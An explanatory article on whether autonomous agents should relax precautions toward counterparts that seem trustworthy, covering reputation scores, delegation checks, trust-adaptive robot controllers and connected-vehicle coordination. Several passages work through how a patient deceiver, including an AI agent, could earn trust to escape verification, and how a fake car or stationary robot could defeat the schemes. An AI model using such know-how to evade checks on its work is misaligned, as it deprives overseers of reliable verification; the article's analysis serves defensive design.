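# Should an AI agent's caution depend on how trustworthy other agents seem?

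## What it means for caution to depend on trust

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks with some independence. It plans steps, uses tools such as a browser or a payment account, and often deals with other agents. Some of those agents make mistakes, some serve owners with different interests, and a few may try to cheat. Precautions against them take time and money, so a designer has to decide whether an agent should take the same precautions with all of them or fewer with those that seem trustworthy. Designers of robots, connected cars and online markets face the same choice.

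Delegation is a common case where an agent must decide how cautious to be. Suppose a company's purchasing agent asks an outside agent to collect prices from thirty suppliers. The purchasing agent can then look the prices up again or accept the list unchecked. Looking up every price again would undo most of the work saved by delegating, but accepting the list risks paying a wrong or rigged price. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes that delegators monitor and verify an agent's work less when they trust it more. Low-trust agents would have caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with high reputations would work with very little intervention.

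A *safety margin* is whatever an agent keeps in reserve against harm from others. Here it is the check; elsewhere it can be physical distance, a speed limit, a spending cap or a withheld permission. The *counterpart* is another agent whose behaviour affects the outcome. Its *trustworthiness* is how it will behave when it could do harm. Nobody can observe that in advance, so an agent relies on a *trust score*, a numerical estimate of trustworthiness based on evidence. *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) also distinguishes trust, which is a belief, from actual trustworthiness, and calls trust appropriate only when the two match. If the task is driving a car, too much trust can end in a crash, and too little means walking although a capable driver was available.

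What an agent should do depends on its alternatives as well as on how much it trusts another agent. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) gives the example of an old, worn rope hanging from a third-floor window. A sensible person would refuse to climb down it in a fire drill. With the same opinion of the rope, they would climb down it in a real fire because staying inside would be more dangerous.

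An agent can base its trust score for a counterpart on its own record of their dealings or on what others report. *Reputation* is a trust score built from the reports of many observers. Reports help most with strangers, where an agent has no record of its own, but they can be wrong or dishonest, and Jøsang notes that personal experience typically carries more weight. According to *Explaining reputation assessments* (2020), an agent using the TRAVOS system starts from its own record, asks witnesses only if its confidence in that record is below a set threshold, and discounts reports from unreliable witnesses. Wang, Hang and Singh (2014), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, score witnesses like any other service provider, by comparing each report with what the reported agent then does. A witness whose wrong report claimed to rest on a hundred observations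 loses more trust than one whose wrong report claimed to rest on one.

### Three policies

Under *fixed caution*, an agent keeps the same safety margins toward every counterpart, though the margins can differ from task to task. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 20 university students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, for five common tasks. The students gave it wide autonomy for advice but wanted to confirm actions that were irreversible and visible to others. Their demand for approval was strongest for an email task of only moderate stakes, at 4.65 on a 5-point scale, while a high-stakes task with a verifiable result drew no such reaction. The students dealt with a single agent, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have treated several agents with different records. It does suggest that a policy can ignore a counterpart's record and still vary caution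 sensibly by task.

An agent with *trust-adaptive caution* reduces its margins as the trust score rises and increases them as the score falls. The purchasing agent checks a new counterpart's lists and stops checking after it has seen enough good ones.

The third policy is trust-adaptive caution with a *floor*, a minimum safety margin that no trust score can lower. Tomašev and colleagues want floors for financial transactions and health data, where some verification steps would be mandatory. They worry that an agent that skips expensive checks can undercut one that doesn't. A floor can also be random. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, study a strategy that checks its partner every round until cooperative moves outnumber uncooperative ones by a set amount, then checks only occasionally, with a probability of one in four in most of their runs. Falcone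 and Castelfranchi, in a passage Jøsang quotes, write that some damage is so large that an agent may refuse the risk however small its probability. This also supports floors, because a higher trust score reduces only the estimated probability of the damage, not its size.

### Estimating trust by counting

A common way to turn a record into a trust score is to count outcomes. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, take the number of good outcomes plus one and divide it by the number of all outcomes plus two:

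trust score = (good outcomes + 1) / (all outcomes + 2)

A counterpart with seven good outcomes and one bad one scores 8/10, or 0.8. The extra one in the numerator and two in the denominator come from the rule's starting point. Before any evidence, the rule treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. *Trust beyond reputation* (2011) writes this as the distribution Beta(1,1), which has an average of 0.5. Each good outcome adds one to the first parameter, each bad outcome adds one to the second, and the score is the average of the resulting distribution. A single good outcome therefore raises a stranger's score from 0.5 to 0.67, whereas a plain success rate would be 1.

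The score takes little computation, and the method is easy to extend. Two observers can pool their evidence by adding their counts, provided they haven't counted the same dealings twice. Jøsang and Ismail also include a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the old counts each time a new outcome arrives, so that recent behaviour weighs more. The score alone doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. One good outcome in two and 100 in 200 both give 0.5, so Wang and colleagues attach a separate measure of certainty. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the rule to teams of language-model agents and counts failures more heavily than successes. If a failure counts three times, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time settles at a score of 0.75.

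All of this assumes that the counterpart has a fixed chance of success, no matter who is watching. Wang and colleagues state this assumption openly. In their model, each agent has a fixed type, incentives and sanctions don't affect its trustworthiness, and it behaves the same way toward everyone. This is reasonable for many counterparts. A price-collecting program that misreads one currency format will misread it at the same rate whether or not anybody checks the list, so the failures found by checking are a fair sample of those that would happen without it.

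### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose checking another agent's work costs $2 and an undetected failure costs $100. Assume that a check catches every failure and that a failure caught in time does no damage. If the other agent fails with probability f, accepting its work unchecked costs $100 × f on average, while checking always costs $2. Skipping the check is therefore cheaper when f is below 2%.

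After n interactions without a failure, the Beta rule puts the failure rate at 1/(n + 2):

| Clean interactions | Estimated failure rate | Expected cost of skipping the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 |
| 8 | 10% | 10 |
| 18 | 5% | 5 |
| 48 | 2% | 2 |
| 49 | 1.96% | 1.96 |
| 98 | 1% | 1 |

After 48 clean interactions, checking and skipping the check have the same expected loss. After 49, skipping has the lower expected loss. By then the delegator has spent 98 on checks, nearly as much as it would lose from one undetected failure.

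One failure raises the number of interactions needed to reach the threshold from 49 to 99. If an undetected failure costs 1,000, the counterpart needs 499 clean interactions, so a record that is long enough for small jobs is far too short for big ones. A delegator that overlooks this is easy to exploit, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. If the delegator discounts older outcomes with a forgetting factor of 0.9, the count of good outcomes can never exceed 10. The estimated failure rate then never drops below about 8%, and the delegator in this example never stops checking. It needs a factor of about 0.98 or higher to reach the threshold.

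The safety margin disappears abruptly, with full checking up to the threshold and none after it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, find similar jumps in a richer model, where a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system, or delegate it and verify the result. For a given amount of verification, the worker's payoff is linear in the probability of delegating, so the best choice is either always to delegate or never to. A tiny difference in the ability to spot errors can move a rational worker from careful oversight to none. The AI system in their model, like the coin, succeeds at a fixed rate for a given task.

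The calculation is unreliable when the counterpart knows the rule, because it can do forty-nine jobs carefully so that the fiftieth goes unchecked. A *patient deceiver*, an agent that behaves well until it has won trust and then does harm, reaches the threshold with the same 98% score as an honest agent. The best time for it to strike depends on how long the dealings will last. The delegator measured how often the counterpart fails under inspection and used that rate to predict how often it fails without inspection. The two rates are the same for a faulty program but can be very different for a strategic agent.

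The problem gets worse after the threshold, because once the agent stops checking, it also stops gathering evidence. Unless failures come to light in some other way, the score stays at 98% whatever the counterpart does next. Random checks partly fix this. Checking one task in four costs 0.5 per task on average, but a counterpart that now fails every time still gets an average of three failures through before a check catches one, for a loss of 300. If the counterpart is honest and really does fail 1.96% of the time, which is near the threshold, each spot check costs only 0.04 more than it saves.

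In 2002, Jøsang and Ismail described a real case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of the men had earned good ratings, partly by rating each other and partly by making honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through.

### Incompetent, self-interested and hostile counterparts

An incompetent counterpart fails because it can't do better. A self-interested one does harm when it has more to gain than to lose. For example, it might favour a supplier that pays it a commission if it expects nobody to check. A hostile counterpart aims to do harm and may accept a loss to do it. All three can have a record of 49 clean jobs and a score of 98%.

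Combining incompetence, self-interest and hostility in a single trust score is a problem because each calls for different precautions. Counting past errors works for incompetence, and the delegator can save its checks for tasks the counterpart finds hard. A self-interested counterpart responds to penalties and the chance of being caught, so random checks change its behaviour as well as measure it. Neither method is reliable against a hostile counterpart. Spending caps and withheld permissions are more useful in that case because they limit how much the counterpart can reach, and therefore how much damage it can do.

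Researchers distinguish between agents that are incompetent and agents that mean harm, but their scoring methods often don't. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (2018) names selfish, antisocial and unreliable agents as problems that a robust system must handle, yet the Beta models it reviews record only success or failure. The evidence itself may also be ambiguous. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an outsider who can't see how an agent carried out a task has trouble telling incompetence from malice. Centeio Jorge and colleagues borrow a model from research on organisations that splits trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the other party) and integrity (keeping to principles the other party accepts). This is the right kind of split, but they then combine the parts as a weighted sum, so great ability can make up for ill will.

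Nipu and colleagues keep five scores for each agent, including one for whether its claims are reliable and one for how cooperatively it behaves. Instead of adding the scores, they combine them so that the result stays close to the lowest. An agent has a permission only while the combined score and the particular scores required for that permission all clear their thresholds, and the system recalculates at every step. It is designed to catch an agent that remains agreeable while it starts to make confident false claims. The system withdraws such an agent's permissions within a few interactions, whereas a controller that looked only at cooperative behaviour would leave them in place. The researchers support this with proofs and a numerical simulation, which assume that each of the five dimensions has an informative test. An agent that passes all five tests until it gets the permission it seeks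 would still get through.

### The case for adapting and the case against

If caution is strict and fixed, the burden of checking can stop cooperation from starting. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses the term "multi-agent security tax" for the observed trade-off in which stronger controls reduce harmful behaviour but also slow collaboration and worsen task performance. Perret and colleagues simulate a population whose members play repeated games and copy strategies that earn more. One strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then repeats its partner's last move, so it has to check every round. Tit-for-tat becomes much rarer once each check takes away a quarter of what a round of mutual cooperation earns. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which cheating earns more whatever the partner does, adding strategies that check less after trust has formed raised cooperation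 at every size of deduction that they tried, even when they also added a strategy designed to win trust and then cheat. Checking less also means that players overlook some accidental slips that would set two tit-for-tat players retaliating against each other. In coordination games without such slips, however, the trust-based strategies hardly raised cooperation. An earlier analysis of the same idea, *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020), found that trust-based strategies do best in long interactions of intermediate importance.

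One objection to adapting caution to trust is that it reduces the safety margin even when nobody is cheating. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,488 exchanges in which one language-model agent asked another for help and the second held sensitive information. In one scenario, the first agent needed a project team's total payroll for a budget, and the second could give only that figure or also disclose individual salaries. The researchers set the second agent's trust to low, medium or high. Higher trust made the task more likely to succeed, but it also made the agent more likely to disclose more than the task required. Because the researchers assigned the trust directly, they measured its effect on the safety margin, not how easily a deceiver could earn it. The deeper objection is that adapting caution to trust rewards deceivers for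 looking trustworthy, which fixed caution does not. Tomašev and colleagues count the value of a good record in the policy's favour, because an agent with a reputation to lose has a reason to behave. Jøsang and Ismail note that an agent can also exploit its reputation through one fraudulent transaction with a high gain. How far caution can be reduced before such fraud becomes attractive varies with the game. When Perret and colleagues cut spot checks from one round in four to one in twenty-five, cooperation rose in the two milder games they studied and fell in the prisoner's dilemma.

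## Robots that let cooperative robots come closer

A mobile robot's safety margin is the distance it keeps from other robots and how fast it gives up that distance. Large margins force detours, and in a crowded space they can stop a robot from reaching its goal. Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou (2022), in *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a controller that scores nearby robots and lets those with high scores come closer. In their example, a robot is about to cross the path of another that isn't adversarial but won't give way. With a fixed, large margin, the first robot backs off and strays far from its route. If it has enough evidence that the other won't chase it, it can slow down, let the other pass and carry on.

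In this scheme, trust changes the safety margin through a single adjustable number, so one can calculate how a given amount of trust affects a robot's speed and stopping distance.

### Limiting the speed of approach

A *control barrier function* is a quantity, h, that measures how far a robot is from danger. It is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. In the simplest case, h is the distance in metres to a collision. The controller lets h shrink, but no faster than α times its current value:

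rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

With α = 0.8, a robot may approach an obstacle at 4 m/s from 5 m away, at 2 m/s from 2.5 m and at 0.8 m/s from 1 m. The permitted speed falls to zero as the distance does, so a robot that obeys the rule can approach the boundary but never cross it. A small α makes the robot slow down early, and a large α lets it come close quickly. At every instant the controller starts from the motion that would best serve the robot's own task and changes it as little as possible to satisfy the rule for every other robot. In most such controllers α is fixed. Parwana and colleagues let it vary and call the result a *rate-tunable* control barrier function.

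Whether a robot can obey the rule depends on its brakes. Suppose the obstacle is stationary and the robot can brake at 4 m/s², so that its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by 8. At a distance of 5 m:

| α | Permitted speed | Stopping distance | Braking needed to keep obeying the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 m/s | 2 m | 3.2 m/s² |
| 2 | 10 m/s | 12.5 m | 20 m/s² |

With α = 0.8, the robot stops 3 m short of the obstacle. With α = 2, it hits the obstacle at nearly 8 m/s, even if it brakes as hard as it can from the start. The last column is α times the speed, because the permitted speed has to fall in proportion to the distance. At 5 m, this robot can stop in time only if α is below about 1.26.

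A low α isn't enough on its own, either. At 20 m, α = 0.8 permits 16 m/s, and stopping from that speed takes 32 m. The robot also needs a speed limit or, better, a rule that accounts for its stopping distance. Kim (2026) states in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* that when a robot moves toward a wall, its distance from the wall must be at least its speed squared divided by twice its maximum braking deceleration.

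### How a robot scores its neighbours

The trust score in this scheme runs from −1 to 1 and combines two observations. The first is the margin by which the counterpart's motion satisfies the rule. The robot works out its own best evasive move, given its obligations to all the other robots, and uses that to calculate the worst motion by the counterpart that it could still handle. The further the counterpart's actual motion is from this worst case, the higher the margin score.

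Second, the robot observes whether the counterpart leaves its route to be safer. It assumes that this route is a straight line to the counterpart's goal, then compares the route and the counterpart's actual motion with the direction that would increase h fastest. A counterpart that turns toward the safer direction gets a higher direction score than one that turns away. *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (Parwana and Panagou, 2023), a longer paper on the same method, shows why the margin alone isn't enough. In its example, one robot comes straight on at speed 2 while another approaches at a 45-degree angle at a speed of about 2.8. Both reduce the distance at the same rate, but the second deserves more trust because it isn't heading for a collision. If a robot doesn't know where a counterpart is going, it can assume the worst case, that the counterpart is chasing it, and raise its trust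 if the counterpart doesn't.

The two scores, each between 0 and 1, combine as follows:

- If the margin score reaches a threshold, trust = (margin score − threshold) × direction score.
- If it falls short, trust = (margin score − threshold) × (1 − direction score), which is negative or zero.

A positive trust score raises α and a negative one lowers it, at a rate that depends on the score. Each robot keeps a separate α for every other robot, and two robots need not trust each other equally.

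One weakness is that the trust score can stay positive while a counterpart charges at the robot. Suppose the robot can retreat at 2 m/s, and a counterpart that was going to cross in front of it instead charges straight at it at 3 m/s. The example uses an α of 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 and the scoring functions from the 2022 simulation. When the charge begins 5 m away, the rule lets the gap shrink at 4 m/s. The robot could hold that rate to 1 m/s by retreating, which leaves 3 m/s to spare. The margin score is then 0.995, the direction score 0.76 and the trust score +0.38. The trust score is still positive at 2 m, at 0.03, and falls to −0.07 at 1.5 m.

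So a counterpart charging head-on keeps a positive trust score until it is about 2 m away, because almost any motion looks comfortable from a distance. Meanwhile, the positive score raises α, which relaxes the robot's standard for judging the counterpart, so the same motion scores higher. If α has reached 2 by the time the counterpart is 2 m away, its trust score is +0.38 instead of 0.03.

### A pursuer that earned trust

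Parwana and colleagues tested the controller in a simulation with six robots. Three used it to travel to assigned goals, a fourth chased one of the three, and the other two crossed the area without reacting to the other robots. The three had no information about which robots were which, and each started with α = 0.8 toward all the others. When the controller adjusted α based on trust, the three stayed near their planned paths and arrived on time, but when α was fixed, they strayed far from their paths and missed their goals.

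The pursuer itself started with positive trust. Parwana and colleagues explain that an α of 0.8 is already very conservative, so the pursued robot could relax it, stay near its path and still avoid a collision. This is a reasonable defence of the outcome, but it means the score measured how much room the pursued robot had, not whether the pursuer was hostile. Parwana and Panagou acknowledge that their labels describe motion, not intentions, since a harmless robot can look uncooperative when a third robot forces it to swerve. They want a slow pursuer to cause less caution than a fast one.

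The threshold value reported in the 2022 paper can't be right. The paper defines the threshold as a number between 0 and 1 but gives its value in the simulation as 1.0. The margin score approaches 1 without reaching it, so trust could never be positive at that threshold, yet the plots show positive trust. The 2023 paper gives the same range but no value.

The longer paper also gives a different account of the fixed controller. When Parwana and Panagou fixed every α at 0.8 in a similar scene, the controller reached a point where no motion satisfied all the rules at once. For the comparison, they therefore set α to 2.0 between the three travelling robots and 0.8 toward the rest. These settings depended on identifying the three robots in advance, information the adaptive controller never had. The fixed controller still steered too far away from the others and missed the goals.

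That result favours adapting, but the comparison lacks a run with a higher fixed α toward every robot. Trust raised α even toward the pursuer, so some of the benefit may have come from being less cautious overall. The published runs can't separate this effect from the benefit of telling robots apart.

In the 2023 simulation, trust in the pursuer was instead near zero or slightly negative as it approached its target. Trust became positive when the pursuer slowed down near the target, and α toward the pursuer rose for a while. The pursuer slowed because its controller reduced speed as the remaining distance shrank, not because it planned to deceive. A *patient deceiver* could slow down on purpose and gain the same increase in trust and α.

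### What the safety proof assumes

Parwana and colleagues prove that a robot obeying the rule never crosses the boundary, as long as α varies smoothly. At the boundary h is zero, so α × h is also zero whatever α is, and h cannot decrease under the rule. Trust therefore changes how fast the robot approaches without moving the boundary, which is a floor in the sense used for delegation.

The proof assumes that the robot has unlimited control, meaning that its motors and brakes can do whatever the rule requires. In the braking example, at α = 2 and a distance of 5 m, the rule requires braking at 20 m/s², but the robot can manage only 4 m/s², so the guarantee no longer holds. Parwana and colleagues acknowledged this problem and left limited control for later work. It mattered less in their simulation because the robots took velocities as direct commands and could stop at once.

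In Kim's simulations, raising α led to collisions only for robots with inertia. In each setting, a robot made 100 trips through a space with ten obstacles. Robots that set their velocity directly never collided at any α from 1 to 5, or under a crude rule that only forbade overlap at the next instant. Robots with inertia, which could accelerate or brake at no more than 5 m/s², followed a two-stage version of the α rule. They had no collisions with α at 1 or 2, but they collided in up to 33% of trips at 3 and up to 82% at 5. Kim adds that when obstacles move, even robots that can stop at once are guaranteed to be safe only if the obstacles' speed is limited.

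Parwana and Panagou do include control limits in the 2023 paper, and they add a step that adjusts α so the controller can still find a permitted motion. In one test, a car followed a slower one that braked for ten seconds. With fixed parameters, the controller ran out of permitted motions before the 50-second test ended. With the adjustment, the car kept its minimum distance. One parameter rose from 0.7 as the car neared its braking limit and later returned to 0.7.

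α can therefore rise for a reason unrelated to trust. In the charging example, the robot retreats at 2 m/s from a counterpart moving at 3 m/s, so it can't keep the gap from shrinking by 1 m every second. At a distance of 1 m it can satisfy the rule only if α is at least 1, and at 10 cm only if α is at least 10. Parwana and colleagues describe the extreme case of a robot surrounded and trapped by adversaries. Its α grows without limit until h reaches zero, and then it can't avoid the collision.

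The proof also assumes that sensors measure every robot's position perfectly, but real sensors have some error. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) adapts a barrier's parameters to the robot's uncertainty about its own state.

A deceptive robot would most likely exploit the remaining assumption, that prediction errors stay within a known bound. It can't change another robot's brakes, and it would have to interfere with sensors or messages to falsify measurements, but it can change its own motion at any time. In the 2022 simulation, each robot's controller allowed for another robot's velocity to change by at most 10% in a step of 0.05 seconds. The researchers checked this bound by watching the simulated robots, all of which moved smoothly. The bound fails when a stationary robot starts to move, because 10% of zero is zero and the controller predicts that the robot will never move.

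Suppose such a robot has stood still long enough for another robot's α toward it to reach 2. If the other robot can brake at 4 m/s², it may then be approaching at 4 m/s when it is 2 m away, with exactly enough room to stop. If the standing robot now advances at 1 m/s, the two collide. If α had stayed at 0.8, the approaching robot would have been moving at 1.6 m/s and would have stopped with nearly 1.3 m left to back away.

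Parwana and Panagou replace the percentage with a fixed maximum change per step, which removes the problem with stationary robots. A deceiver can't exceed this maximum if it is based on what the robot's motors can physically do. The maximum is less reliable if it is learned from past observations, as Parwana and colleagues also suggest, because those observations would be of the deceiver's own behavior.

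### Adapting to prediction error instead of trust

A robot can also adjust its margins to how well it has been predicting others, without judging whether they are cooperative. Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, add a correction, λ, to the rule:

rate of change of h + α × h + λ ≥ 0

A negative λ makes the rule stricter. The robot forecasts the paths of the people around it. After each period, it compares the forecasts with what happened and calculates how much looser its rule was than the one it would have used with perfect knowledge, taking the worst case over all people and moments. If this gap exceeds the designer's target, λ goes down; otherwise, it goes up.

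They tested the method by sending a simulated robot through recordings of real pedestrians on the Stanford campus. The pedestrians couldn't react to it. In one scene the results were:

| Target for the gap | Time to goal (seconds) | Video frames in collision |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 19.2 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 19.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 19.2 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 18.6 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 14.6 | 18 |
| No adaptation | 13.9 | 14 |
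| No adaptation, perfect forecasts | 13.9 | 13 |

The strict targets removed every collision but made the trip 38% longer. In a second scene, the best setting cut collisions from 13 frames to 2 and added less than 0.2 seconds. Perfect forecasts barely helped without adaptation, because much of the trouble came from the robot's failure to follow its own commands exactly. The extra caution therefore made up for these errors as well as for poor forecasts.

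Huriot and Sibai prove a limit on the average gap over time, provided that the errors are bounded and the controller can always find a permitted motion. The limit holds even if somebody chooses the pedestrians' movements to defeat the forecasts. They state that this doesn't guarantee that collisions won't happen. Prediction error has the same weakness as a trust score, because a single ambush after a long predictable period hardly changes the average.

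An advantage of the λ method is that it limits how far good behaviour can relax the rule. When forecasts are perfect and λ changes in small steps, λ settles at a value with the same sign as the target, so with a negative target the rule stays stricter than normal however predictable everyone is. The 2022 trust formula has no such limit, and α keeps rising as long as trust is positive. With the λ method, though, the robot has one λ for everyone, so a single erratic pedestrian makes it more cautious toward all the others.

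Trust can also mean confidence that someone is paying attention. In *Trust-Aware Safe Control for Autonomous Navigation* (Ejaz and Inoue, 2024), a self-driving car estimates from camera images whether a pedestrian has made eye contact, is using a phone or keeps changing posture. In a driving simulator, the car was more careful around inattentive pedestrians. This is a sensible use of trust because the main danger is a person who hasn't noticed the car, and pedestrians have little to gain from faking attention.

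Berducci, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adaptive Safety for Multi-Agent Systems*, do not use an explicit score. Their robots interact directly with other agents and learn by trial and error which barrier settings keep safety violations below a chosen limit. Any learned setting may be unsafe around an opponent unlike those in training. Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025), in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, warn that a model can be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, and that a bad setting does direct harm because it changes which motions the safety rule allows.

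Their remedy is to test each candidate setting before using it. Several neural networks predict what would happen over a short horizon if the robot adopted the setting, given the real limits of its motors and brakes. The system rejects a setting if the networks disagree too much or the predicted risk is too high, then picks the remaining setting with the best expected progress. In simulations with wheeled robots, drones and a car model, this method was less conservative than fixed settings and kept collisions rare. A reliable check would reject α = 2 in the braking example, whatever the trust score. The check deals with the robot's own physical limits, but its prediction can still be wrong if the other agent changes its behaviour afterwards. The 2022 scheme uses trust to change α, and Kim and colleagues describe the systematic design of rules for changing α as an open problem.

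### Relying on others to give way

Robots on the same team often save effort by sharing the duty to avoid each other. Under an equal split, two robots 5 m apart with α = 0.8 may each approach at 2 m/s, for a combined closing speed of 4 m/s. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) assigns more of the duty to robots that can manoeuvre easily. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) presents a way to learn how far each agent departs from its preferred motion for the sake of shared safety. In *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025), robots negotiate with their neighbours over which robot is responsible for avoiding each collision, and each then enforces only its share of the rules.

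These schemes divide the duty by ability or convenience and assume that every robot will do its share. If one of the two robots above approaches at 3 m/s instead of 2, their combined speed is 5 m/s, which breaks the rule although the other robot kept to its share. Even when every robot is honest, one with several duties at once may have no permitted motion left. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) points out that existing ways of dividing the duty don't rule this out, and it offers a test that each robot can run on its own share.

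The opposite approach is to expect nothing from outsiders. *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats pedestrians and human drivers as agents whose actions nobody can prescribe, and has the controllable robots compensate for whatever those agents do. The robots share estimates of everyone's position, and each tightens its own version of the rule enough to satisfy the common one. The method doesn't use a trust score, so the robots don't reduce their margin around an outsider that behaves well. The proof assumes that the system starts in a safe state, that at least one robot observes each outsider, and that there is a limit on how much every agent can change its motion. Unlike the 2022 scheme, it doesn't require the robots to know that limit.

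A designer can also use trust only to add protection. In *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2023), cars keep their usual constraints and add further constraints for vehicles with low trust.

Robots that cooperate on a task need to agree on things such as a meeting point or a common heading, and a dishonest member can lead the group off course. *Predictive & Trust-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Renganathan, Mondal and Tsourdos, 2025) bases trust on whether a neighbour keeps to its announced plans. At every step, each agent announces where it expects to be over the next 15 steps. Its neighbours compare the new plan with the previous one and trust it most when the two stay within a set distance of each other at every point. Each agent then moves toward its neighbours' positions, giving more weight to those it trusts now and has trusted in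 the past.

In simulations with 20 agents, a random quarter either behaved erratically for 200 of the 500 steps or refused to move for 90, and the network still reached agreement. This test easily detects erratic agents because their plans keep changing, but an agent that announces a harmful plan and sticks to it counts as completely trustworthy under the same formula. Renganathan and colleagues concede that a smarter adversary might still influence the group, and they leave open how many adversaries the method can withstand.

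## Connected vehicles at an intersection and cars that do not exist

Self-driving cars that share data by radio could cross an intersection without traffic lights. *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2023 paper by Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, describes a scheme for this in which cars add constraints for vehicles with low trust. Each car reports its position, speed and acceleration to a roadside computer, the coordinator. The coordinator puts the cars in order, normally first come, first served, and tells each one to keep clear of the car directly ahead in its lane and, at each point where two paths merge, the car due to pass just before it.

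The safety margin is the gap between cars. A car must stay behind each car on its list by at least 3.78 m plus the distance it travels in 1.8 seconds. At 15 m/s, the minimum gap is 30.8 m.

The coordinator depends on the cars' own messages, so an attacker with a radio can register cars that don't exist. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many separate agents. A fake car can cause a jam by taking a place in the queue and reporting a very low speed. It can also cause a crash. Suppose a fake car, F, reports a position between two real cars, with A in front and B behind, and all three at 15 m/s. B has to stay 30.8 m behind F and has no instruction about A. If F's reported position moves forward past A, B closes up behind F and can run into A.

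F can't do this without breaking a rule itself. As long as F reports a proper gap behind A, and B keeps a proper gap behind F, B is more than 60 m from A. The safety proof in the 2023 paper relies on this because it lets the coordinator detect a violation before the real cars are in danger.

### Four checks and a score

The coordinator runs four checks on every car at every step. In the simulations, passing any of them earned a car 0.6, while the penalties for failing differed widely:

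- The cars that should be able to see it report seeing it (penalty 1,000).
- Its reported starting position and speed are consistent (100).
- Its reported movement is physically possible (50).
- It obeys the rules of the intersection on gaps, speed and acceleration (1).

The trust score is

τ = R / (R + P + h)

where R is the car's accumulated credit, P is its accumulated penalties and h is a constant that keeps the score low while there is little evidence. Before adding new evidence, the coordinator multiplies the old R and P by a forgetting factor, γ.

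The formula adapts one from *A General Trust Framework for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2021), which sets h to 2 by default and also adds half of h to the numerator. That version is the Beta rule. The intersection score doesn't add anything to the numerator, so a stranger scores 0 instead of 0.5.

In *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems*, Müller, Meuser and colleagues (2019) discount old evidence because a car that was accurate long ago may have a worn sensor now. In their system, trust based on old evidence gradually turns into uncertainty. In the intersection formula, R and P shrink while h stays the same, so the score of a car that stopped producing evidence would fall toward 0.

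When a check involves other cars, the coordinator multiplies the evidence by all of their trust scores. This makes it harder for distrusted cars to discredit others, but it can also protect an attacker. With five witnesses that each have a score of 0.9, a penalty of 1,000 falls to 590. If one of the five instead has a score of 0.001, the penalty falls below 1. An attacker could therefore weaken the evidence against one fake car by registering a second, already distrusted one nearby.

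### A low score adds constraints, and a high score removes none

The coordinator uses the trust scores to list the cars that each car must keep clear of. It starts with the car directly ahead and keeps adding the next one ahead until it reaches a car that scores at least 1 − δ, which is 0.9 in the simulations. Without trust scores, the list would include only the car directly ahead. If F scores below 0.9, B must keep clear of both F and A.

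The ordinary spacing rule therefore sets the minimum gap. Even a car with a perfect trust score gets the same gap that every car would get without trust scores, so a patient deceiver can't earn a smaller one. Nor can it earn a faster approach, as it could in the robot scheme.

The extra constraint is also easy to obey. B is at least two gaps behind A until F breaks its own rule, so B doesn't have to brake suddenly if the coordinator promptly adds A to B's list when that happens.

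### When one violation cancels a good record

The safety proof needs F's score to fall below 0.9 as soon as F breaks a rule, even if its record was perfect. From the formula, the score is below 1 − δ when

P + h > R × δ/(1 − δ)

With δ = 0.1, the penalties must exceed one ninth of the credit. A car that always passes all four checks earns 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 per step, and discounting makes its credit level off at 2.4/(1 − γ). The paper doesn't give a value for γ or h. If γ is 0.9 and h is close to 0, a car can hold at most 24 in credit, and a single violation cancels it if the penalty is above 24/9, or about 2.7.

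The penalties of 1,000, 100 and 50 are far above this, but the penalty of 1 is not. A car with a full record that starts to break only the intersection rules, and keeps passing the other three checks, scores as follows:

| Step | Credit R | Penalties P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 24 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 23.4 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 22.9 | 1.9 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 22.4 | 2.7 | 0.89 |

The score stays above the threshold for two steps and falls below it at the third. F has to break the spacing rule to cause a crash, and that rule carries the lightest penalty, so with these values the paper's weights don't meet the condition in its theorem.

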